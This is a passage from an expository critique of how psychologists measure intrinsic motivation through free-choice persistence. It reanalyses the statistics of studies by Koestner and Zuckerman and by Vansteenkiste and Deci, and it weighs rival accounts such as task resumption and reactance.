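Researchers could separate these explanations by using the perceived competence subscale of the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* just before the free-choice period. If the feedback account is right, ego-involved people who think they did badly should keep working longer than those who think they did well, even when the experimenter has given no feedback. Answering the questions might remind participants that they are being judged, so a comparison group would have to skip them.

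## Checking persistence against reported interest

Asking people how well they think they did would show who still wanted to prove their ability when the experimenter left the room, but not what kept them at the puzzles. To find that out, researchers have mostly compared people's free-choice time with their reported interest and enjoyment. If interest keeps people working, those who work longest should report the most interest, as the task-involved participants in the 1991 experiments did. If pressure keeps them working, the link should disappear or reverse. Agreement between persistence and reported feelings is called behaviour-affect congruence.

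Koestner and Zuckerman treat two mismatches between persistence and reported interest as signs of internal pressure. A person may keep working but report no interest, or stop but report a good deal of interest. The second pattern fits an ego-involved person who has just heard praise.

### Why pressure should weaken the link

The stopwatch sum, T = I + P + V, makes the assumptions of the method visible. Let R be the interest a person reports. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together across a group, and the covariance of R with a sum equals the sum of its covariances with the parts:

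cov(T, R) = cov(I, R) + cov(P, R) + cov(V, R)

Among task-involved people, pressure is close to zero for everyone. If they also value the task about equally, only cov(I, R) is left, and it is positive as long as people report their interest with some accuracy. Ego involvement adds cov(P, R), which is negative if the people who enjoyed the task least push themselves hardest. If cov(P, R) is negative enough, it cancels or outweighs cov(I, R).

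Pressure may also be unrelated to how much a person enjoyed the task. In that case the covariance stays the same, but the correlation falls, because a correlation divides the covariance by the spread of each quantity, and pressure spreads out the free-choice times. Ryan, Mims and Koestner found a correlation of .42 between free-choice time and reported interest, which would drop to about .30 if pressure varied from person to person as much as interest does, and independently of it.

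A group that works partly from interest and partly from pressure should usually show a weaker correlation between persistence and reported interest than a group that works from interest alone. For the correlation to vanish, either interest must hardly affect how long anyone works, or the people under the most pressure must enjoy the task so much less that the two effects cancel. Researchers who predict a correlation of zero are therefore making a fairly strong assumption about how completely pressure has replaced interest.

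### Word mazes and a minute alone

Koestner and Zuckerman used the method in their word-maze study, in which students had a free minute after hearing a high or a low score. They first classified the students with a questionnaire of 12 short scenes. In one, a colleague gets the promotion you were hoping for. Students rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to look for reasons in their own performance (the autonomous response), to think the colleague had played office politics (controlled), or to have expected to lose out (impersonal). The researchers labelled each student by whichever of the three totals was highest relative to the rest of the sample, even when the top two nearly tied. This gave 58 autonomous, 52 controlled and 56 impersonal students.

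Controlled students showed more motivation after failure than after success, with t(50) = −2.91. The t statistic is the difference between two averages divided by the standard error of that difference, and the minus sign reflects the order of subtraction. For groups of this size, a t of −2.91 corresponds to a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. Koestner and Zuckerman used a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction, but a result this large would also be significant in a two-tailed test. Among autonomous students, motivation hardly differed between failure and success (t = 0.05).

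These tests use the score that combines free-choice time with speed on the later path mazes. Koestner and Zuckerman justified combining the two measures on the grounds that they were significantly correlated, but the correlation was only .18, so the measures shared about 3 per cent of their variance.

For the congruence check, the researchers compared free-choice time alone with the change in each student's feelings from before the mazes to after the free minute. They measured feelings as the average of six ratings, two each for interest, competence and freedom from pressure. Across the whole sample, free-choice time had no reliable relation to this change. Koestner and Zuckerman concluded that their free-choice period was, in general, not measuring intrinsic motivation, even though students in a pilot test had found the puzzles highly interesting.

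Among the students who failed, the correlation was .20 for the autonomous group and −.34 for the controlled group. To test whether two correlations differ, statisticians first transform each one with a formula that Ronald Fisher devised:

z′ = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The transformation is useful because the standard error of z′ is about 1/√(n − 3), which depends on the number of people, n, and not on the size of the correlation. A correlation of .20 becomes 0.203, and −.34 becomes −0.354, so the two differ by 0.557. The failure condition had 28 autonomous and 29 controlled students, so the standard error of the difference is √(1/25 + 1/26), or 0.280. Dividing 0.557 by 0.280 gives z = 1.99, which Koestner and Zuckerman report as 2.00. By convention, a difference is significant if z exceeds 1.96.

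The difference is barely significant. If the autonomous students' correlation had been .18 instead of .20, z would have been 1.91, below the 1.96 cutoff. Neither correlation is secure on its own, either. Koestner and Zuckerman report the −.34 as significant, but with 29 people it is significant only on a one-tailed test, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −.63 to +.03.

Their footnotes hold two more sets of correlations. The table puts them through the same calculation.

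| Groups compared | Correlations | People | Difference in z′ | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous and controlled, after failure | .20 and −.34 | 28 and 29 | 0.557 | 0.280 | 1.99 |
| Autonomous and impersonal, after failure | .20 and −.20 | 28 and 24 | 0.405 | 0.296 | 1.37 |
| Learning goal and performance goal, all students | .22 and .03 | 83 and 83 | 0.194 | 0.158 | 1.22 |

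The bottom row compares students who expected a percentage score (the learning goal) with students who expected a ranking (the performance goal). Koestner and Zuckerman used only the ratings of interest and enjoyment, so this is the purer test of the congruence idea. The correlation was significant in the learning-goal group and close to zero in the performance-goal group. They took this as support for the 1991 conclusion that task involvement goes with more congruence than ego involvement.

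But they did not test the two correlations against each other, and one correlation can be significant and another not even when the true correlations are equal. With z = 1.22, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than one time in five. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence that the correlations differ.

The impersonal students tended to ease off after failure, yet their correlation between persistence and reported interest was negative, like that of the controlled students, who tried harder. Koestner and Zuckerman had made no prediction for the impersonal group, and with only 24 people the −.20 may be noise. If it is real, a negative correlation is not enough to identify people who persist in order to prove themselves, because it also appears in a group that was inclined to give up.

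### What the feelings were about

The six-item average also complicates the main result. Failure sharply lowered the competence ratings, as one would expect after a score of 39, so a student's fall in "positive affect" partly reflects how bad the score made her feel about her skill. The negative correlation among controlled students could then mean that those who felt least competent worked longest. This would fit the theory of ego involvement well, but it would not show that they found the mazes dull, which researchers must show before they can say that the free minute was not measuring interest.

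The averages for the autonomous group also fit poorly with the congruence that Koestner and Zuckerman describe. After failure, the group's ratings fell by 1.65 points on the seven-point scale, against 1.14 for the controlled group. The difference between the groups was not significant, but a fall of 1.65 is large, yet autonomous students showed as much motivation after failing as after succeeding. If their behaviour followed their feelings, the group as a whole should have shown less motivation after failing. The congruence appears only when autonomous students are compared with one another, and even there it is weak.

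A plausible explanation is that autonomous students had other good reasons to continue. Someone can feel deflated by a poor score and still think the puzzles are worth mastering. That belief is the V term in the sum for measured persistence time, and its effect is easiest to see when the task is uninteresting.

### A dull task that people chose to continue

In *Facilitating Internalization*, Deci, Eghrari, Patrick and Leone used such a task. Participants searched a computer screen for random dots of light and pressed a key whenever they saw one. The researchers varied how the experimenter presented the task. Some participants heard a meaningful reason for doing it, an acknowledgement that they might not enjoy it, and language that conveyed choice. Others got less of this support or heard more pressuring language. The researchers wanted to know how far people would then regulate the behaviour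 themselves, without prompting.

Support led to more self-regulation on the dot task. Intrinsic motivation cannot explain much of this, since few people enjoy pressing a key in response to dots. But a researcher who measured only time would have had to interpret the extra time as intrinsic motivation, as Deci did with the Soma cube.

The experimenters then used the congruence check to determine which kind of internalization had occurred. Deci and colleagues write that in the supportive conditions, people who persisted longer also reported more choice, more enjoyment and a stronger sense that the activity mattered to them. In the more controlling conditions, all three correlations were negative. Deci and colleagues concluded that the supported participants had accepted the task as their own, while the others had introjected it. They give the signs of the correlations but not their sizes, so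 it is hard to tell how much the conditions differed.

The dot experiment is in one respect a better test than the mazes. Koestner and Zuckerman compared students who already differed in personality and may also have differed in many other ways. The dot experiment changed the situation, so the shift from positive to negative correlations is easier to attribute to pressure. The shift is also harder to explain by chance because it appeared on three different questions. These are not three independent results, though, since people who feel free tend to answer the other two questions favourably as well.

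In the supportive conditions, reported enjoyment rose with persistence, even though the task was chosen for being boring. Perhaps people who accept a chore come to enjoy it a little, or perhaps they look back on it kindly after spending several more minutes on it than they needed to. Either way, a positive correlation between time and enjoyment does not prove that people stayed out of interest. The check can help separate pressured persistence from willing persistence, but it does not separate willing people who are interested from those who think the work is worthwhile.

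A researcher who wants to distinguish importance from interest has to ask about importance separately, for instance with the value/usefulness statements of the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)*, and see which better predicts time spent on the task. In the dot experiment both rose with persistence, which suggests that the two would often be difficult to separate. A simpler precaution is to check beforehand whether people enjoy the task at all.

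Much of ordinary life involves valued but dull work, so this line of research moved on to children and their parents. In *A Self-Determination Theory Perspective on Parenting*, Joussemet, Landry and Koestner (2008) list the same three kinds of support and add a fourth, minimizing controlling techniques. They trace this approach to the child psychologist Haim Ginott's advice on setting limits with empathy. They report that in later experiments, such support was associated with fuller internalization of important but uninteresting activities.

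### Are some people simply more consistent?

Two years before the dot and maze experiments were published, Koestner, Bernieri and Zuckerman (1992) applied the congruence check to people of different dispositions in *Self-Regulation and Consistency between Attitudes, Traits, and Behaviors*. They ran two laboratory experiments on intrinsic motivation and sorted participants with the same questionnaire of short scenes. In both, the correlation between what people reported about the activity and what they did was significantly higher among autonomous participants than among controlled ones. Because the difference appeared twice, this is the most direct support for the method among studies that sort people by personality. However, it came from Koestner and Zuckerman's own group, so the 1994 maze results were not an independent check on it.

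Another experiment in the same paper, which did not involve puzzles or free time, compared participants' descriptions of their own conscientiousness with a behavioural measure of it. The behaviour of autonomous people again matched their descriptions more closely.

Koestner, Bernieri and Zuckerman regard this as a sign of an integrated personality, in which attitudes, traits and actions fit together. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2011) likewise list attitude-behaviour consistency among the marks of an autonomous orientation, along with self-esteem that does not depend on meeting standards. But the conscientiousness result complicates the free-choice measure, because autonomous people may simply know themselves better. Koestner and Zuckerman note that autonomous people score higher on private self-consciousness, a tendency to attend to one's own thoughts and feelings. If controlled people are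 worse at judging their own interest, their reports will match their behaviour less well even when interest is what keeps them at the task. In the covariance equation, cov(I, R) then shrinks because R is a poor measure of I, and P need not be involved.

Inaccurate reports would weaken a correlation without turning it negative, so the −.34 among controlled students who failed is some evidence against this explanation, though its wide range limits how much it can show. Random assignment is stronger evidence. In the 1991 experiments and the dot experiment, people were randomly assigned to conditions with or without pressure, so there is no reason why those in one condition should have judged themselves better than those in another. If only personality studies had shown incongruence, differences in self-knowledge might have explained all of it.

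### Groups, numbers and people

Even when the correlations come out as predicted, they show as little about a particular student as the 1991 correlations did. A controlled student who works for the full minute and rates the mazes 6 out of 7 for fun is not necessarily under pressure.

A person behaves congruently if she works longest on the tasks she enjoys most, regardless of how others behave. A researcher would have to observe her many times to establish this, but Koestner and Zuckerman observed each student once, for 60 seconds. This period is also too short to distinguish a student who would have stopped at 61 seconds from one who would have continued for an hour. If many students reached the limit, the correlation between persistence and reported interest shrinks for reasons unrelated to their motives.

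Baumann and Kuhl (2005) compared what people did in a free-choice period with their own preferences. Participants first did a visual task with tempting distractions. People who lack initiative resisted the distractions better under controlling instructions than under supportive ones, but afterwards their free choices departed from their own preferences, which Baumann and Kuhl call alienation. Comparing people's behaviour with their own preferences avoids some of the problems of comparing people with one another, because it matters less whether they all mean the same thing by "fun" or "all right".

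Sample size is a more practical obstacle. If the true correlations were the .20 and −.34 that Koestner and Zuckerman found, a researcher would need about 54 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They had 28 and 29, which gave them roughly an even chance. Detecting a difference between .22 and .03 would take about 420 people per group, and if pressure only weakens the correlation from .42 to .30, as in the example above, it would take close to 800. Laboratory studies of free choice test people one at a time and rarely have samples that large.

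Small samples are a particular problem because the theory predicts no correlation between time and interest in ego-involved people, and a small study will often find none even when one exists. With 20 people in a group, a real correlation of .42 will fail to reach significance more than half the time. A researcher who takes a nonsignificant correlation as proof of ego-involved persistence will therefore find such persistence in many studies, including some in which everyone enjoyed the activity. To claim with any confidence that a correlation is small, say between −.20 and +.20, a researcher needs nearly 100 people in that group, even if the observed correlation is exactly zero.

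The lack of a correlation is therefore much weaker evidence than a direct comparison between groups, and weaker than a negative correlation. So the dot experiment and the correlation of −.34 among controlled students are stronger evidence than the near-zero correlation in the performance-goal group.

The method works best if a person under pressure knows that she isn't enjoying herself. Kazén, Baumann and Kuhl (2003) argue that people can mistake a goal they took over from others for their own, and that the goal then feels as if it suits them. They call this misinformed introjection. Asking such a person whether she has introjected the goal will not reveal it, because she sincerely believes that she chose it. Kazén and colleagues want researchers to use indirect measures that do not depend on insight. Such a student who works hard at the mazes may well report that she loves them, and her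 persistence and reported interest would then be congruent in the data.

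## New puzzles against failed puzzles

A student who mistakes her family's standard for her own interest will give misleading answers on a questionnaire. The puzzle she chooses when the experimenter leaves may be more informative. Deci's observer timed all the puzzles together, so a student who started a new puzzle could get the same score as one who returned to a puzzle she had failed to solve. Reeve and Deci (1996) distinguished between these two choices in *Elements of the Competitive Situation That Affect Intrinsic Motivation*.

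Comparing new puzzles with failed ones is based on the idea that interested people look for novelty and challenge, so they will choose puzzles they have not seen before, while people who have failed with their self-worth at stake want to feel better about themselves, so they will return to the puzzles they did badly on. Time on new puzzles would then measure intrinsic motivation, and time on old puzzles would measure ego-involved persistence. This gives a researcher two scores for each person, whereas a correlation between persistence and reported interest describes only a group.

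Competition suits such a test because it makes people care about the result and some of them lose. In the 1996 experiment, participants solved puzzles alongside an assistant of the same sex who posed as another participant. Reeve and Deci varied whether the participant won or lost and how much pressure the experimenter applied. According to *The Five Self-Determination Mini-Theories Applied to Sport*, a review chapter, the pressured participants heard that winning was all that mattered. Winning raised intrinsic motivation, apparently by making people feel more competent, and pressure lowered it, apparently by making them feel less self-determined.

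Vansteenkiste and Deci add that the losers in that experiment had little intrinsic motivation left but were strongly motivated to prove themselves. They also report that time on new puzzles correlated with enjoyment but time on old puzzles did not, as the reasoning predicts. They then used the same measure in their own experiment and published the time each group spent on each kind of puzzle.

### A rigged contest for three dollars

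Vansteenkiste and Deci recruited 80 undergraduates, 55 women and 25 men, and randomly assigned 16 to each of five conditions. The task was Happy Cubes, a spatial puzzle that students assembled to match drawings of three-dimensional shapes. In four of the conditions, students believed they were competing with someone of the same sex in the next room. There was no competitor; the experimenter sat in that room, watched through a one-way mirror and followed a script to announce the winner of each puzzle over an intercom.

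He told these students that they would have four minutes for each of four puzzles and would earn $3 if they beat their opponent. He said it did not matter whether they worked out how the puzzle worked, because "the important thing is to win the competition". The script gave each side one win in two practice rounds so that the opponents would seem well matched. In the real contest, the student always won 3–1 in one condition and lost 3–1 in the other three.

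The control group worked alone, were told to do their individual best, and heard nothing about their performance. The winners heard that they had won and would get the $3. The plain losers heard only that they had lost. The praised losers also lost, but the experimenter had told them beforehand that solving three of the four puzzles would put them ahead of 70 per cent of earlier participants, and afterwards he told them that they had met this standard. The rewarded losers were given the same standard and praise, and got $3 for meeting the standard.

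The researchers chose puzzles that every student could solve at least three times out of four. The five groups took about the same time to solve them, so although they received different feedback, they performed almost equally well.

The experimenter then came in, said that the puzzle-solving part was over, and left for six minutes on the pretext of fetching a questionnaire. The four puzzles from the contest lay at one end of the table and two unused ones at the other, and there were magazines to read. An observer who knew neither the hypotheses nor the student's condition timed how long the student worked on the new puzzles and on the old ones. Afterwards the students rated from 1 to 7 how much they had enjoyed the puzzles and how good they felt they were at them.

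### Where the six minutes went

The table gives the average number of seconds that each group spent on the puzzles, out of a possible 360.

| Group | New puzzles | Old puzzles | Total | Old puzzles' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 205.1 | 18.3 | 223.4 | 8% |
| Winners | 217.4 | 6.6 | 224.0 | 3% |
| Plain losers | 95.0 | 27.5 | 122.5 | 22% |
| Praised losers | 199.6 | 33.8 | 233.4 | 14% |
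| Rewarded losers | 66.4 | 78.3 | 143.5 | 55% |

(The rewarded losers' two times add up to 144.7, so one of the published figures is probably slightly off.)

Rewarded losers spent less time on new puzzles than plain losers did, 66.4 seconds to 95.0, but more time on puzzles overall, 143.5 seconds to 122.5. All of their extra time went to puzzles they had already worked on. An observer who measured only total time might have concluded that the $3 had revived some of their interest.

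This comparison shows how the two scores can disagree, but neither difference is statistically significant. Vansteenkiste and Deci report t = 0.64 for new puzzles, and their published averages and standard deviations give a t of about 0.4 for total time. These results don't show that the reward left losers less interested than losing alone did.

Comparing the rewarded losers with the control group is a better test. The rewarded losers spent 80 seconds less on puzzles overall than the control group, which was not a significant difference (t = 1.55). On new puzzles, they spent 139 seconds less (t ≈ 2.95). A researcher who timed only the total could have missed the loss of interest. Likewise, the five groups differed clearly in time on new puzzles (p < .01) but only marginally in total time (p < .10).

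The plain losers were also less interested. They spent significantly less time on new puzzles than the control group or the winners, and reported less enjoyment than either. Praise seems to have prevented this, since the praised losers spent about as long on new puzzles as people who had not competed. For these groups, total time and time on new puzzles support much the same conclusions, because few students spent long on the old puzzles.

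### Turning two times into two motives

Separate times for new and old puzzles give a second equation to go with the stopwatch sum. To keep the algebra short, count the time people spend because they value the task together with the time they spend out of interest, I. Suppose that people spend a share a of their interested time on old puzzles, and a share b of their pressured time, P. Then:

New = (1 − a)I + (1 − b)P

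Old = aI + bP

In its pure form, the method assumes that a is 0 and b is 1, meaning that interest never leads anyone to an old puzzle and pressure never leads anyone to a new one. The control group had no contest to make up for and spent 8 per cent of its time on old puzzles, so 0.08 is a reasonable guess for a. No group in the experiment was certainly working from pressure alone, so we have to assume a value for b. The next table gives the solutions to the equations for two values of b.

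| Group | Interest if b = 1 | Pressure if b = 1 | Interest if b = 0.75 | Pressure if b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain losers | 103 | 19 | 96 | 26 |
| Rewarded losers | 72 | 73 | 45 | 100 |

Under both assumptions, the rewarded losers have less estimated interest and more estimated pressure than the plain losers, but the amounts are much less certain. The rewarded losers' estimated interest falls from 72 seconds to 45 if pressured people spend a quarter of their time on new puzzles. If b were below about 0.54, their estimated interest would be negative, which is impossible.

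There is reason to doubt that b is close to 1. A student who has just lost a contest wants to show that she is good at Happy Cubes, and solving a new one may be better proof than repeating one whose answer she knows. She may also prefer to avoid the puzzles that remind her of losing. But a puzzle she has already solved is a safe choice, the kind Nicholls expected ego-involved people to make. To estimate b, a researcher would need a group with a strong reason to prove themselves and almost no interest in the task, such as people who find the puzzles dull but believe they measure intelligence.

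### Does enjoyment follow the new puzzles?

Vansteenkiste and Deci checked the method as the 1991 experiments had, by its agreement with reported enjoyment. Across the 80 students, enjoyment correlated significantly with time on new puzzles (.23) but not with time on old puzzles (.05). They took this as a sign that time on new puzzles is a good index of intrinsic motivation.

But the difference between the two correlations, .23 and .05, gives a z of only about 1.0 after Fisher's transformation and an adjustment for both coming from the same students. If those were the true values, a researcher would need about 550 students to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

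Some of the .23 also comes from differences between the conditions. The plain losers enjoyed the puzzles less than the other groups did and spent less time on new puzzles than most of those groups. That alone could produce a positive correlation in the whole sample, even if enjoyment and persistence were unrelated within each condition. Removing these differences, using the published averages and standard deviations, leaves a correlation within conditions of about .16 for new puzzles and .07 for old ones. Neither is significant with 80 people, and the gap between them is half what it was in the whole sample.

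Enjoyment also correlated .25 with total time, slightly higher than with new-puzzle time. This is harder to reconcile with the method, because if time on old puzzles were mostly pressured and unrelated to enjoyment, leaving it out should have raised the correlation. Students spent so little time on old puzzles that leaving it out could not have changed the correlation much, and new-puzzle time and total time were nearly the same measure (they correlated .88). Still, the correlations give no reason to prefer either measure.

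Vansteenkiste and Deci also tried the older group-level check on the same students. Total time correlated .34 with enjoyment among the 32 winners and controls, just short of significance, and .16 among the 48 losers. They note that the first correlation is more than twice as large as the second, but the difference is not significant (z of about 0.8). They call these analyses preliminary and conclude that both approaches are reasonable. The results for both are in the predicted direction but too imprecise to show that either works.

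Enjoyment may be a poor standard for judging new-puzzle time, because the reward affected the two differently. The rewarded losers spent the least time on new puzzles of any group, yet their average enjoyment was 5.15, close to the control group's 5.31 and marginally above the plain losers' 4.62. Vansteenkiste and Deci had predicted that the reward would reduce time on new puzzles without reducing enjoyment. People enjoy the sign of competence in a reward for doing well, but they also experience the reward as control, which makes them less likely to take up the activity unprompted.

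Their own analysis supports part of this explanation. Perceived competence accounted for the differences in enjoyment between the plain losers and the other groups, but it was not significantly related to time on new puzzles. So a person's reported enjoyment may depend largely on how well she thinks she did, while her choice of puzzle also depends on something else. A researcher who accepts this can still trust the new-puzzle measure, but can no longer properly test it by its correlation with enjoyment.

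### Which losers went back

The main prediction about old puzzles was that the three losing groups would spend more time on them than the winners and the control group. They did, averaging 46.5 seconds compared with 12.5, a significant difference (t = 2.10). Vansteenkiste and Deci regard this as evidence that losing made people persist to prove their worth.

Most of the effect comes from the rewarded losers. The plain losers, who had the clearest reason to feel bad about themselves, spent only nine seconds more on old puzzles than people who had never competed. Without the rewarded group, the remaining losers average 31 seconds against 12.5, and the difference is no longer significant (t ≈ 1.5). Some of the remaining difference is due to the winners, who hardly touched the old puzzles.

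Even within the rewarded group, a few students probably account for most of the time spent on old puzzles, which averaged 78.3 seconds with a standard deviation of 124.7. Since nobody can spend less than zero seconds on a puzzle, a standard deviation this much larger than the average usually means that many people spent almost no time and a few spent several minutes. In a group of 16, three or four students who went back to the old puzzles for nearly the whole period would be enough to produce that average.

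The students' ratings of their own competence raise another problem. If people return to old puzzles to repair a damaged sense of worth, those who feel they did badly should spend the most time on them. The plain losers rated their competence lowest, at 3.66 on average, while the rewarded losers averaged 4.94, slightly above the control group. Yet the rewarded losers spent almost three times as long on old puzzles as the plain losers. Across the whole sample, perceived competence and time on old puzzles were unrelated (r = −.03).

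Feeling competent at a puzzle is different from feeling worthy, so losing the contest may still have bothered the rewarded losers. But the praised losers had lost the same contest, and they averaged 33.8 seconds. The only difference between the two groups was the $3 for solving the puzzles. Perhaps the payment made those four puzzles seem like the important ones, in which case returning to them would be an after-effect of the reward and have little to do with self-worth. Vansteenkiste and Deci concede that they cannot tell how losing affected the comparison between praise and reward, and recommend repeating it with people who have not just lost.

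### Other reasons to pick up an old puzzle

The rationale for the method concerns puzzles on which people had done badly, but the observer timed work on any puzzle from the contest. The losers had solved at least three of the four within the time limit and had lost because their imaginary opponent was faster. A loser might return to a solved puzzle to try to solve it faster, but she might equally return to it because it was easy and she had a few minutes to fill. The measure also does not distinguish a wish to restore self-worth from an urge to resume an unfinished task, although that urge can apply to at most one of the four puzzles.

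The number of new puzzles could matter as well. There were only two, and the students had been solving similar ones in under four minutes each. A quick, interested student could finish both before the six minutes were up and have only old puzzles left to work on. The observer would have recorded any time she then spent on them as ego-involved persistence. The winners and the control group spent so little time on old puzzles that this can't have happened often, but a researcher could rule it out by leaving more new puzzles.

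A deeper problem is that interest does not always lead people to something new. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (2017) reviews several theories of what makes people curious. One, that novelty attracts them, fits the method well. In George Loewenstein's information-gap theory, people become curious when they notice a gap in what they know, and a nearly solved puzzle leaves one. Another theory holds that people enjoy tasks on which they are making progress and lose interest in tasks that are too easy or too hard, so a student who was getting faster at a puzzle might go back to it for pleasure, while a student who had not understood a puzzle at all would leave it alone.

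The evidence on whether people seek out such gaps is mixed. Loewenstein observed that people willingly expose themselves to things they know will make them curious, such as puzzles. But *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) also recounts four experiments by Ruan and colleagues in which most participants turned down the chance to have their curiosity aroused and then satisfied. Those participants were choosing whether to become curious. A student who has just struggled with a puzzle is already curious about it, so their reluctance is weak evidence of whether she would go back to it.

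People can also want to do well without tying their self-worth to it. Reeve and Deci found that participants who placed more importance on doing well tended to have more intrinsic motivation. Such a student could return to a puzzle she had been slow at because she wanted to master it. An observer would see her make the same choice as a student who returned because she could not bear having lost.

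The most direct way to find out why people go back to puzzles is to ask them about each kind separately, as van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues did in their tangram study. They told all the students that the puzzles tested each student's ability to process visual information. During seven free minutes, students could work on the puzzles they had failed to solve, start new ones that supposedly belonged to another study, or read a magazine. The old puzzles were therefore failed puzzles, as the method requires.

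Students who had worked on puzzles then rated their reasons for doing so, first for one kind of puzzle and then for the other. The reasons included enjoyment, usefulness, pressure from other people and a need to prove to oneself that one was a good puzzler. The ratings for old and new puzzles correlated between .85 and 1.00, and Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues averaged them. If people took up new puzzles out of interest and old ones to prove themselves, a student's reasons for the two should have been much less alike.

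These correlations do not quite refute the method. A correlation reflects how people rank relative to one another, so it would stay high if every student rated the need to prove herself one point higher for old puzzles than for new ones. Comparing the average ratings would reveal such a shift, but the researchers combined the two sets of answers. Students who answer the same questions twice in a row may also repeat their answers out of habit. And the ratings depend on the students' insight into their own motives, while the choice of puzzle was meant to make that insight unnecessary.

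The tangram study also gives some reason to think that total time can follow enjoyment even when everyone has heard ego-involving instructions. Time on all the puzzles correlated .41 with the enjoyment students had reported before the free period, as high as in the early studies without such instructions. But half of these students had succeeded, and the published correlation does not separate them from those who had failed, the group whose persistence should not have matched their enjoyment.

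## Rival explanations and the effect on reward research

Students in the tangram study could return to puzzles they had failed to solve, and they might do so without thinking about their own worth. They might dislike leaving a puzzle half done, feel annoyed at having failed, or just want to get better at puzzles. If motives like these kept people working after a poor result, the experiments on ego involvement would need a different explanation.

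### Unfinished puzzles

In 1928 the psychologist Maria Ovsiankina interrupted people during small tasks and found that most went back to the tasks when they could, though nobody asked them to. She was building on Kurt Lewin's idea that forming an intention creates a tension that lasts until the person carries out the intention. On this account, a student returns to a puzzle to finish it, whether or not she thinks it measures intelligence.

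Ghibellini and Meier (2025), in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, pooled 21 publications on the tendency to resume interrupted tasks, now called the Ovsiankina effect. On average, about 67 per cent of people resumed the task. The rate ranged from 36 per cent in a study of children to 100 per cent in a study of 20 students. More than a quarter of all the participants came from one online game with 875 players, and without it the average falls to about 64 per cent.

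Ghibellini and Meier compare the 67 per cent with a chance rate of 50, but there is no reason to think half of people would go back if they felt no urge to finish. Someone waiting alone may pick up a half-done puzzle out of boredom. In a 1969 experiment, patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe memory loss, resumed a puzzle that some could not remember starting, but they had 20 minutes to fill. A better baseline would be how often people go back to similar tasks they have already finished. Boredom cannot be the whole explanation, though, since in a 1933 study people resumed their tasks even when they had interesting alternatives.

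An urge to finish should affect task-involved and ego-involved students alike, and it gives no one a reason to start a new puzzle. Koestner and Zuckerman's students could do three more mazes in their free minute, so the urge does not easily explain why controlled students tried harder after a low score. It also does not easily explain the 1991 experiments, in which both groups had the same task. It could explain them only if ego-involving instructions made the urge stronger. This is possible under Lewin's theory if people form a firmer intention to solve a puzzle that seems important.

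A 1986 competition experiment by Reeve and colleagues is harder to reconcile with ego involvement. A time limit interrupted 181 students at their puzzles. Some had won, some had lost and some had not competed. Winning made students more likely to resume, and had an even larger effect on how long they then continued. If people go back to repair their self-worth, the losers should have been more likely to return. Perhaps losing to a stranger was too mild a threat, as being ranked seems to have been in Koestner and Zuckerman's study. The students also kept working on puzzles they had finished, so the urge to finish cannot explain all of their free-choice time either.

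### Losing control

Failure can also make people try harder through reactance, the motivation to regain lost freedom or control. In 1975 Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm combined reactance with learned helplessness, the passivity that can follow repeated failure. They proposed that people who expect to control an outcome try harder when they first fail, then give up once they are convinced that nothing they do will help.

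*Reactance and helplessness following exposure to unsolvable problems* describes a test of this idea in which undergraduates worked on one, four or no unsolvable problems and then a different cognitive task. After one unsolvable problem, students who tended to blame themselves for bad events were more frustrated and hostile than students who blamed circumstances, and did better on the next task. After four, the students who blamed themselves felt more incompetent than the others and did worse.

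Koestner and Zuckerman similarly expected controlled students to try harder after a mild setback and give up after a harsh one. Students who blame themselves for failing may well be those whose self-worth is at stake, so the experiment fits both accounts. The experiment also measured performance on an assigned task, and students' effort on such a task may differ from their choice to continue when they could read a magazine instead. Still, Koestner and Zuckerman's motivation score included performance on later mazes, which reactance could have raised.

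According to the sociologist Peggy Thoits, experiments have produced inconsistent findings on whether uncontrollable events lead people to give up or try again. Wortman and Brehm's model and the helplessness model both predict that people will work at a problem they believe they can control, so evidence that people try again after one poor score does little to distinguish even these two models.

Reactance and ego involvement lead to different predictions when nobody has failed. In the third 1991 experiment, ego-involved people who received no feedback had lost no control that they knew of, yet they stayed longer, though the difference was only a tendency. An experimenter could also test the two explanations by letting people who have failed choose the next puzzles themselves. Having a choice should relieve reactance, but an ego-involved student would learn nothing from it about how clever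 she is.

### Wanting to do well

Elliot (2000) describes a common account in which feedback affects intrinsic motivation by changing how competent people feel. That account alone predicts that people will stop sooner after a poor score. To explain why people persist after failure, we also have to assume that people who feel incompetent want to become competent.

That wish need not involve self-worth, so it should be at least as strong in task-involved people and should come with interest and little tension. The 1991 experiments are evidence against it as a full explanation, because the ego-involved group stayed longer after a poor score without a matching increase in enjoyment.

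Self-affirmation, such as writing about a cherished friendship, could provide a sharper test. It should not improve a student's skill at puzzles, so if she wants to master them, she should continue as before. If she is defending her self-worth, she should find it easier to stop. Vohs and colleagues found that affirmed people let go of goals more readily, but they measured imagined quitting and later performance, so a researcher would still need to put the writing exercise just before a free-choice period.

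The achievement-goal researchers dispute the more basic assumption that wanting to look able damages interest at all. In two experiments in 1996, Andrew Elliot and Judith Harackiewicz found that only performance goals aimed at avoiding failure undermined intrinsic motivation, and that the effect depended on how absorbed people were in the task. *The trichotomous achievement goal model and intrinsic motivation* extended the work to young adolescents, a motor task and instructions that strongly stressed evaluation. Avoidance goals again reduced intrinsic motivation, while mastery goals and performance goals aimed at success left it at the same level.

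If that is right, someone who stays to outdo other people may be fully interested. But equal free-choice times would not show this, so the claim needs measures of interest that pressure does not raise. Rawsthorne and Elliot's pooled figures for reported interest give the claim some support. When they excluded Butler's classroom studies, performance goals lowered interest by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

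The two traditions may also be studying different states. *Achievement Goal Theory at the Crossroads* (Senko, Hulleman and Harackiewicz, 2011) describes a continuing debate about which features of performance goals matter most. A chess player who wants to win has a performance goal, but she is ego-involved only if losing would make her think less of herself. Telling students to outperform others probably makes some of them ego-involved and leads others only to want to win.

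Ego involvement fits the overall pattern better than its rivals do, mainly because it predicts that feedback will have opposite effects on the two groups. But each rival could have contributed to the recorded time, and an urge to finish or a wish to improve would operate even in a well-run experiment. A breakdown of that time should therefore include a separate term for each.

### The circularity objection

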